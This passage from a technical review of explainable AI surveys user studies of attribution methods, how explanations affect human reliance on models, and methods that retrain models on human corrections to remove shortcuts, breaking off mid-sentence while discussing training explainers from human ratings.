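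In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. They never saw explanations of the test inputs, and the model was wrong on half of those inputs, so guessing the true label didn't help. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

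Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in at least one test. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. Showing a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18, but this method uses a network built for the purpose and so isn't post hoc. No method clearly helped with film reviews. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 20 overlapping comparisons, and the experiment found two. The intervals are also wide, so the other methods may have had useful effects that the experiment missed.

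In one of the failures, LIME's weights gave readers no sign that the model would rate an altered review negative. The original review, which the model had rated positive, called a film bittersweet, simple in form and rich in human events. LIME attributed 0.91 of the score to its constant term and gave five words weights below 0.04 each. The altered review changed three of those words. After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

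Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran forward simulation on a much larger scale, with 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios involving images. A given attribution method helped much more in some scenarios than in others. In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel concludes that attribution maps are good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but don't help in complex ones.

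Baer and colleagues report that the 2021 experiments found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's predictions. On some datasets, people made worse predictions with methods that scored better. This is compatible with Baer and colleagues' own result, because real methods also differ in how cluttered their maps are, and a more faithful map may be harder to read. The methods' scores also often differed only slightly, whereas Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight, and by a large amount.

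### Decisions made with a model's help

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 online participants a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked them whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

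The network had misclassified many of the photographs, including some adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to cause an error. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
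| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, which most people don't know well, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs significantly lowered accuracy. Explanations tended to make participants accept the network's mistakes on adversarial pictures of dogs. The heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body but no feature that would identify its breed.

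Heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest to match the normal mix of ImageNet photographs. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. But all three kinds of heatmap, including the kind that ignored the classifier, put people about 6 to 8 points ahead of the program, so the benefit can't have depended much on information about the network. Perhaps the heatmaps drew attention to the object.

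Nguyen and colleagues also found that automated scores for heatmaps correlated only weakly with the accuracy of people's decisions, at 0.22 at most and close to zero in most cases. The three scores measured how well a heatmap covered the labelled object, which a faithful heatmap need not do, though researchers sometimes cite the result as evidence about faithfulness.

A model's explanations can raise joint accuracy just by making people agree with it more often. Nguyen and colleagues report that Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this in a study of text tasks, where explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendency with every explanation except the salient-object maps. People who saw those maps rejected more labels, so they caught more of the network's errors without having better information about the network.

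*HIVE* (2021) reports a similar problem from studies with nearly 1,000 participants, who saw explanations from Grad-CAM and from three networks designed to be interpretable. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions and didn't help them tell which predictions were correct. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and that, for networks that compare a picture with learnt examples, it hid the scores showing how strongly each example matched. The objection about scores doesn't affect the result for Grad-CAM, which has no such examples.

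Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem persists with newer kinds of AI help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy barely changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. Their accuracy remained far below the 76% that the researchers had given as the AI's past accuracy, so they may also have rejected many correct answers.

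Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In their experiments with mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check. The results for dogs fit this argument, because someone who doesn't know the breeds can't use a heatmap to check the label. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

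### How much could an explanation have helped?

When explanations fail to improve decisions, the cause may be the explanation, the people or a task that leaves no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out the room for improvement first. They imagine an ideal user who knows how inputs and true answers go together in the data, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. If u(a, s) is the value of action a when the truth is s, the most that information about individual cases can add is

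Δ = average over cases x of [ max over a of E(u(a, s) | x) ] − max over a of E(u(a, s))

The first term is the ideal user's score when they can see each case, and the second is their score when they have to choose one action for all cases.

The explanation doesn't appear in this formula. It is computed from the input and the model's output, so it can't add any information to them, and the ideal user gains nothing from it. An explanation can only help people who don't fully use the information they already have.

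Suppose that 60% of hotel reviews are genuine. Always answering "genuine" is right 60% of the time. If an ideal reader could judge 90% of the reviews correctly from the text, Δ is 30 percentage points. But if people already judge 85% correctly without help, an explanation can add at most 5 points. A gain of 1 point in an experiment would then be weak evidence against the explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this idea to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without explanations, they achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, and LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of 2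 points to a gain of 1. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment.

The hotel study also included heatmaps that highlighted random words, which raised accuracy by 7 points. Because the confidence intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap, much of the benefit may not have come from what LIME found. As with the salient-object maps, better decisions don't show that people learnt anything about the model.

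The same paper cites a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement on average. That average includes tasks with little room for improvement, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on tasks with more room.

Because every text is different, the researchers had to group similar texts to estimate what an ideal user would do, and the estimate depends on the grouping. They also tried the method on an audit, where the task was to judge from a network's internal features whether it had been trained on toxic comments. The three most important features were nearly enough for an ideal user, but showing them raised measured accuracy by only 2 points. In the audit, a language model made the decisions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation, so the audit is weak evidence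 about human auditors.

### How people reason from attributions

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted the outputs of classifiers from five features, such as the alcohol and sulphates in a wine. Some explanations gave signed attributions, showing which class each feature supported. Others gave only the importance of the features that supported the prediction, without showing which class was predicted.

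When shown signed attributions, all the students eventually used the same strategy. They added up the evidence for each class, often looking only at the longest bars, and chose the class with more. This works when the attribution method satisfies completeness, but students can do it without knowing how the features affect the model. High accuracy while the explanation is visible is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

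With unsigned scores, the students' strategies varied. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the most important features. Others guessed which class each feature supported and added up the scores. One student looked only at whether vinegar taint was more important than alcohol and ignored how much of either the wine contained.

The researchers then tested 335 people online and inferred which strategies they used by fitting a model of each strategy to their answers. People who had trained with explanations generally still predicted better without them than people who had never seen any, so they had learnt something about the classifier. Depending on the dataset, 32–65% of sessions after training with signed attributions still matched the adding strategy. In the others, people seemed to rely instead on a few features they considered important in general. When unsigned scores were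 visible, 22–35% of sessions best matched a strategy that ignored them. These shares are uncertain because each fit used only 18 answers and about 14% of participants best matched random guessing.

People also draw unsupported conclusions from attributions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine correctly identified the features with the largest attributions, but four also thought the attributions showed what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and should be raised. An attribution doesn't indicate which way the score will move if the feature changes, as the function g(x) = 4x − 3x² showed.

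Seeing more kinds of explanation didn't reliably correct such mistakes. When the participants saw three kinds side by side, some kept using their favourite for every question and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, using either attributions or curves that show how the score changes as one feature varies. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Without help, people gave that response to 28.7% of these questions for attributions and 16.4% for curves. When the answer could be found in the attributions, people were right 67.6% of the time.

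Other participants had first practised with a chatbot, which wasn't available during the test. When the chatbot only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, recognition of unanswerable questions rose to 49.7% for attributions and 34.3% for curves. When it also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, recognition rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose as well, so participants hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. However, someone who knows exactly what an attribution means can still be misled by an unfaithful one.

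### What ratings leave open

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. The ratings did not predict whether people then answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve predictions.

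In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the people who saw fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among people whose heatmaps were only 55% correct, 37% agreed, although that group predicted barely better than chance. Ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near zero when they weren't. Ratings were therefore least informative about flawed explanations, which developers most need to detect.

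Some researchers still judge what explanations do for people by ratings alone. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient maps from three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The first kind had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause errors, and the third combined adversarial training with a layer that smooths the network's internal signals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the first kind, 2.99 for the second and 3.33 for the third. Trust in the classification rose in the same order, from 2.02 to 3.08 to 3.14. In a direct comparison, 58% of the students found the maps from the third kind the most comprehensible.

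The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, and some praised them for matching the object better. But faithfulness changed much less than the ratings. On an automated deletion test, the score for gradient maps rose from 0.22 to 0.23 for pictures of clothes and from 0.20 to 0.24 for small photographs. The networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from about 90% to 80%, so the students gave higher trust ratings to networks that made about twice as many mistakes on these pictures, although the networks resisted adversarial changes far better. Nobody asked the students to predict an output or find an error, so the study can't show whether the cleaner maps taught them anything about the networks.

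## Training experiments in which people correct explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, developers retrain the model on people's corrections to its explanations, whereas ratings leave the model unchanged. The main test is whether the retrained model is more accurate when a shortcut the original model relied on no longer predicts the label.

### What a correction adds

Suppose a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 predicts y. In the training data, y equals x1, and x2 is a copy of x1. The output is (w1 + w2)·x1, so every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only x1, and (0, 1), which uses only the copy. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these pairs, and the usual penalty on large weights, w1² + w2², is smallest at (1/2, 1/2). If x2 stops copying x1 after training, the model with those weights returns 1/2 instead of 1 for the input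 (1, 0).

A person may know that x2 is only a watermark. Replacing the usual penalty with λ·w2² makes (1, 0) the best solution without lowering training accuracy. The person can see from the explanation that the model uses x2, but must already know that it shouldn't. If someone penalised w1 by mistake, training would select (0, 1), which fits the training data just as well, so the data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

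### Penalties and rewards for explanations

A deep network has no single weight for each feature, so Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient. Their loss, often called RRR after the paper's title, adds up three terms:

- right answers: −Σn Σk ynk · log ŷnk
- right reasons: λ1 · Σn Σd ( And · ∂/∂xnd Σk log ŷnk )²
- small weights: λ2 · Σi θi²

The "right answers" term is the ordinary training loss, where ynk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷnk is the probability the network gives that class. The "right reasons" term uses And, which is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. This term grows when a small change in a marked feature would change the log probabilities, and examples without marks add nothing to it. The last term discourages large network weights θi. The constants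 λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the two penalties.

Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. If the network turns a score z into a probability p, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, so it almost vanishes when the prediction is confident. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z, so the penalty still acts on confident predictions but disappears at p = 1/2.

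Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. λ1 is harder to choose. Developers normally pick such constants by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, accuracy may be highest with no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about equal in size.

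"Right for the Right Reasons" tested its loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, it got about 96% of the test pictures right, as did the same network trained on ordinary digits.

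In another test, small coloured pictures followed two rules at once, and either rule was enough to classify them. The network always learnt the rule about the corner pixels. Penalising it for using the corners made it learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the data. Only 50 were needed when every training batch included some of them.

The same paper describes a way to search for alternative networks without any marks. A program trains a network, then trains another with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients, and repeats the process. An expert can then choose among networks that rely on different features. On the decoy digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, although some later networks relied on the squares again.

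Other losses use different explanations. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, write the loss of a method called HINT as

(1/N) · Σn (explanation of xn − Mn)²

where the mask Mn is 1 on the regions that a person considers relevant. HINT therefore rewards a network whose Grad-CAM map resembles the person's mask. This asks more of the person, who has to know the right reason and not just recognise a wrong one. CDEP, another method, divides the activity in each layer into a part that comes from the marked region and a part that comes from the rest of the picture. It then penalises the marked region's contribution to the output. Unlike a gradient, this contribution can be large even where the output has levelled off.

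### Corrections as new training examples

A developer can also use corrections without changing the loss. Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, from 2019, turns them into additional training examples. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the loop:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Select an unlabelled example, usually one that should be informative.
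3. Show a person the example, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
4. Ask the person for the correct label and for any components that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.
5. For each of these components, make c copies of the example with that component altered and the label unchanged.
6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, and repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

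If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label, and the program doesn't use the explanation. The altered copies are for the remaining case, in which the model is right for the wrong reasons. Ordinary labelling can't correct such a model because its answer already matches the label.

In the linear example, one copy is enough. The original input (1, 1) with label 1 requires w1 + w2 = 1. A copy with x2 changed to 0 and the same label requires w1 = 1, so w2 must be 0. The model doesn't have to be differentiable, so the method also works for decision trees.

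Schramowski and colleagues list three ways for the program to alter the component: replace it with a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. The third can fail if every example in the class has the shortcut. In the linear example, every training input with label 1 also has x2 = 1, so the copy would be identical to the original.

### Decoys, leaves and horses

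Schramowski and colleagues tested both approaches on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with the same kind of decoy square as in the digits.

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| 1 counterexample per picture | 93% | 82% |
| 3 counterexamples per picture | 92% | 85% |
| 5 counterexamples per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

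A program, not a person, supplied the corrections. It knew where the squares were and gave a complete and accurate correction for every training picture. The results show that good corrections can remove a known shortcut, but not that people would supply corrections that good.

A study of sugar beet leaves examined a shortcut that the researchers had not planted. They placed discs of healthy and infected leaf on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera. A network told the two groups apart with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). This seemed suspiciously high, because about half the infected samples had no visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network identified infected samples largely by the agar, and measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves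 reflected light differently.

A plant physiologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. The researchers applied this one judgement to all pictures by marking everything outside the leaf, then retrained the network with a penalty on gradients at its last convolutional layer. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%, and the maps now highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots. The maps are weak evidence of success because the researchers had used them to choose the strength of the penalty.

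Their stronger evidence comes from editing the test pictures. When they replaced the background with its average colour, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average of whole pictures instead, the original scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one 82%. The corrected network did better with both replacements, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on which one they used. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour pictures of the same leaves, where the researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 and never made the network ignore the background completely.

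They also returned to the horse photographs with the watermark, using five classes from PASCAL VOC. After they penalised gradients on the watermark, the maps no longer highlighted it, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Only horse pictures had the watermark, so the network may have lost accuracy because it stopped using a clue that still worked on the test set. The penalty may also have damaged useful features. Testing networks trained with and without the penalty on horse pictures with the watermark edited out would help distinguish these explanations.

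### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on the decoy digits, the decoy clothes and photographs of skin lesions. They measured accuracy and how much of the shortcut's area still had attribution above a threshold based on the average. The table gives the results for the clothes, where a network trained without decoys was right 89.1% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Decoy highlighted by the gradient (%) | Decoy highlighted by LIME (%) |
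|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3 | 25.0 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on the gradient (RRR) | 89.4 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 2.1 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 87.6 | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 76.7 | 15.9 | 40.2 |
| HINT | 58.2 | 29.4 | 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7 | 8.1 | 31.1 |

The gradient penalty restored normal accuracy and removed the decoy from the gradient maps, but LIME still highlighted more than a quarter of the decoy. Since accuracy had recovered, the network can't have depended much on the decoy, so at least part of what LIME highlighted was probably wrong. The clean gradient maps don't independently confirm this, because training had directly minimised those gradients. Attributions had also highlighted unused watermarks in the planted-shortcut experiments.

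HINT raised accuracy on the digit images from 78.9% to 96.6% but failed on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues think rewarding attention to the object wasn't enough to overcome the decoy. That may be only part of the reason, because HINT's formula also penalizes attribution outside the mask.

They also varied the quality of the corrections. When the masks covered only the top half of each decoy, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on the clothes by 24.2 percentage points, compared with 31.1 for complete masks. The gain from counterexamples fell much more, from 29.4 points to 3.4, because the altered copies still contained half the decoy.

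A further test used masks on an empty part of the picture, away from the object and the decoy. These masks carry no useful information, so they shouldn't change accuracy. But CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits with them and 18.2 with correct masks, so almost none of its improvement there came from the content of the corrections. The penalty on influence functions, which measure how training examples affect a prediction, lowered accuracy by 22.1 points on the digits and 37.3 on the clothes. An experiment on corrections therefore needs a control group with meaningless masks.

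In the skin lesion pictures, the known shortcut was a coloured patch beside some lesions. Friedrich and colleagues removed pictures with patches from the test set, so a network that had stopped relying on patches might be expected to score higher. However, no correction method beat the uncorrected network's accuracy of 88.4%. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the highlighted share of the patch fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed the same. The researchers count the cleaner maps as an improvement in their own right, but the maps are not evidence that the model itself improved.

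### From a corrected map to a corrected model

A model can keep its shortcut by moving to another version of it. Suppose the linear model has a third feature, x3, which is also a copy of x1. A penalty on w2 still allows any solution with w2 = 0 and w1 + w3 = 1. If training also keeps the weights small, it selects (1/2, 0, 1/2). An explanation now gives x2 zero, as the person wanted, but half the output still depends on the copy x3. The person can notice this and correct x3 next if they see the full list of weights, but not if they only check whether x2 has disappeared.

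Something like this may have happened with the skin lesions. After the correction for coloured patches, the maps highlighted dark corners in some photographs, which the researchers hadn't known about. They see this as a benefit, since another round could correct the corners too. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier work in which suppressing one shortcut made a model rely more on others. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that many remedies also require someone to know the shortcut beforehand. Penalising a marked region is one such remedy.

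A gradient penalty can also miss the shortcut that it targets. Let x2 be 1 if a watermark is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the network compute

h(x2) = ReLU(3·x2 − 1) − ReLU(3·x2 − 2)

This function is flat up to x2 = 1/3, rises to 1 at x2 = 2/3 and is flat afterwards. Its gradient is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero on every training picture. Yet removing the watermark lowers the output by 1. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from a decision boundary. A counterexample without the watermark would expose the problem, because it directly tests the effect of removing the watermark.

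Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks with better saliency maps also generalise better. They first used artificial pictures in which a network had to count crosses but could use the position of a box instead. On these pictures, networks whose maps shifted to the crosses usually generalised better.

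They then created two tasks from real chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the patients with this condition in the training data came from one of two sources. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the patients with pneumonia in the training data had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns, so a network that relied on the source or the direction would do badly.

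The researchers compared several ways of using masks:

- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference this makes to the network's internal activity.
- A simpler control trains the network only on the shuffled pictures.

Accuracy is again the chance that a patient with the disease scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers scored each map by dividing the area where it overlaps the mask by the total area the two cover.

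| Training | Heart: accuracy | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pictures only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The overlap here is for gradient maps, though Viviano and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients and occlusion. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best accuracy, but its maps matched the experts' boxes slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask's maps matched the boxes best, but its accuracy was no better than guessing. On the heart task, the network trained on shuffled pictures generalised best, but its maps were no closer to the mask than before.

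Several methods that used the masks improved accuracy when the shortcut reversed. However, the researchers could not use the map to tell which networks had improved. Across individual training runs, they found no clear relationship between overlap and accuracy on the real X-rays, and they came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose whether a model has learnt a shortcut.

A defender of map correction could object to several features of the study. The mask for the heart task was just a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, so high overlap didn't mean that the network relied on the heart. Viviano and colleagues also mention that a network can learn shortcuts inside a mask. For example, a difference in contrast between two X-ray machines affects the lungs as well as the shoulders. They also acknowledge that they used small samples and extreme changes between training and test data.

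The poor result for RRR may partly reflect how the researchers chose its penalty. They searched values from 0.0001 to 10 and settled on 0.0001 for both tasks, so the penalty was almost switched off. Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the networks and losses differ. These objections limit what the study shows about particular methods, but they give little reason to infer a better model from a better map, because map quality and accuracy did not consistently improve together even for methods that worked.

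The study also supports the warning about tuning. Viviano and colleagues had chosen penalties using validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed. When they repeated the experiment with validation data that shared the shortcut, they couldn't use those data to tune the penalties, so they set them all to 1. ActDiff's accuracy on pneumonia then dropped to 0.33, below the 0.37 of the ordinary network. They recommend taking validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital, which can be done without knowing what the shortcut is.

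### Gender classification

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a network from using the surroundings to classify people as male or female. They applied CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two to 1,830 photographs, each showing one person and labelled by the first author. The corrections again came from a program, which treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. CAIPI made copies of a photograph with the background altered, for instance by inverting its colours.

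The maps generally moved towards the person, but accuracy fell below the original 74.58% in 20 of the 22 settings. The paper highlights a rise to 75.42% with CAIPI, a difference of about two photographs in a test set of 257. The setting with the best maps raised their overlap score from 0.316 to 0.502 but lowered accuracy to 66.10%. As with the horses, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the model no longer using clues that still worked on the test set.

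Satriani and colleagues also report fairer results, because women's share of the errors in that setting fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But errors rose for both women and men, and the shares became more equal because they rose faster for men. With 257 test photographs, the percentages correspond to an increase from about 35 to 45 errors for women and from about 30 to 42 for men.

The outline also includes clothes, so a network that classifies people by stereotyped clothing could satisfy the correction completely. The researchers note this limitation, which applies whenever a mask can mark the region a network should use but not the features it should use within that region.

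### What people do when they correct explanations

Most of these experiments replace the user with a program that makes no mistakes. An exception is the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, described earlier, in which crowd workers improved a text classifier by striking out words. Striking out a word takes a moment and applies to every text, but drawing outlines on thousands of medical images is slow and may require a specialist. The physiologist's rule about backgrounds took little effort because it applied to every leaf, but a shortcut whose position varies must be marked separately in each image.

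The number of marks needed varies widely. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked pictures to overcome the decoy, while counterexamples needed many more. These experiments used simple shortcuts and exact masks, so a real project may need more marks.

Automatic segmentation takes less effort but can mark the wrong thing. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, show a photograph of dogs in which a general segmentation model mainly marked the surroundings. When they blurred everything outside the masks, trained classifiers were more accurate with masks from a network they had trained for the task than with the general model's masks. The comparison favours their network because they trained it to preserve a classifier's confidence. They also prove that a mask which leaves out relevant features can't lower the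 best achievable error on familiar data, and raises it if those features carry additional information. A correction that is too strict can therefore raise this error even when it removes a shortcut.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) summarises conflicting results on whether correcting a model affects people's trust in it. In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw correct outputs first came to rely too much on the system and made more mistakes, while those who saw errors first underestimated it. Participants in the 2021 experiment couldn't correct anything, so it isn't clear that the result applies to people who do.

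Schramowski and colleagues asked 106 people to watch a simulated model improve from 50% to 100% accuracy on tiny black-and-white pictures. Trust in the model's rule rose with accuracy when people saw no explanations or correct ones. It did not rise significantly when the explanations showed a wrong rule, even though accuracy still reached 100%. Letting explanations guide trust is sensible, but it creates a risk of overtrust after a correction, because training against one kind of explanation map can remove a shortcut from that map while the model keeps using it. People who rely on the map would then have no reason to withhold their trust.

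Pesenti and colleagues tested in December 2025 whether the order of a model's errors affects the corrections people make. They showed 713 online participants blurred photographs, each containing a face, with a box that supposedly marked what a classifier had used. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, and nobody retrained a model with the answers.

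In the first experiment, 359 people checked the model's boxes on 40 photographs, and 60% of those boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. After people's corrections, the boxes covered 75–76% of the face on average in all three groups. The order of errors had its clearest effect on difficult photographs with misplaced boxes. There, the boxes drawn by people who had seen many errors early covered 19% of the model's box area, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they deferred to the model slightly less.

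The second experiment divided the task into two sessions, with a pretend model update between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the participant's group. In the second, all 354 participants saw the same photographs and boxes. Accuracy in the second session was 78% in all three groups, and the groups agreed with the model about equally often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed, and conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of training.

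Ordinary mistakes were much larger than the order effects. In the first experiment, the final boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs but only 62% in difficult ones. People also made correct explanations worse. On difficult photographs where the model's box was exactly right, their final boxes overlapped it by only 67% on average. These participants knew what a face looks like and had been told that the box should surround it, whereas a specialist looking for an unfamiliar shortcut has more time but isn't told what to look for.

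It is still unclear how much such errors would harm a model. The half-covered decoys in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison suggest that a gradient penalty still works when marks are incomplete. But a misplaced box can also mark part of the relevant object as irrelevant. The comparison's meaningless masks didn't test this, because they avoided both the object and the decoy. In the linear example, this mistake corresponds to penalising w1, which leaves training accuracy perfect and makes the model depend entirely on the shortcut.

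## Written explanations and training on human ratings

Choosing the better of two explanations takes less effort than correcting one, and the person choosing doesn't need to know which features the model should have used. Companies already train language models on such choices, and a developer can train an explainer, the program that produces the explanations, in the same way. If a language model writes its own explanations, this training also changes the model being explained.

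### Response times as feedback

An early attempt to learn from people's reactions used their speed instead of their opinions. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for the model M with the largest value of

p(data | M) · p(M)

where the first factor is high for accurate models and the second for readable ones. Researchers usually replace the second factor with a simple count, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. Lage and colleagues measured it. They gave people a model and an input, asked what the model would output, and subtracted the average response time from a fixed maximum.

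Every measurement requires a study with people, so they first trained hundreds of decision trees and considered only the accurate ones. They then used a statistical model of the results so far to choose which tree to test next. Machine learning researchers served as readers, and their response times fell over ten rounds on both datasets. The search led to trees with few nodes and short paths on mushroom records, and to trees that used few features on census records, so no single count, such as the number of nodes, would have worked for both. An earlier pilot with crowd workers had failed because response times varied too much between people.

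A short response time is a good sign here because the tree people read is the model itself. For neural networks, Lage and colleagues proposed timing people on a small tree fitted around each input, which had to match the network on 90% of nearby cases. They tried this only in simulations. Response times would measure how easy the surrogate is to read, but not whether it is right about the network in the remaining cases. A related study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that extra lines and concepts slowed readers down, while repeating a variable had no significant effect.

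### From comparisons to a trained explainer

Training on opinions usually takes three steps. First, raters see an input with two explanations, u and v, and choose one. The developer then fits a reward model r, which gives each explanation a score such that

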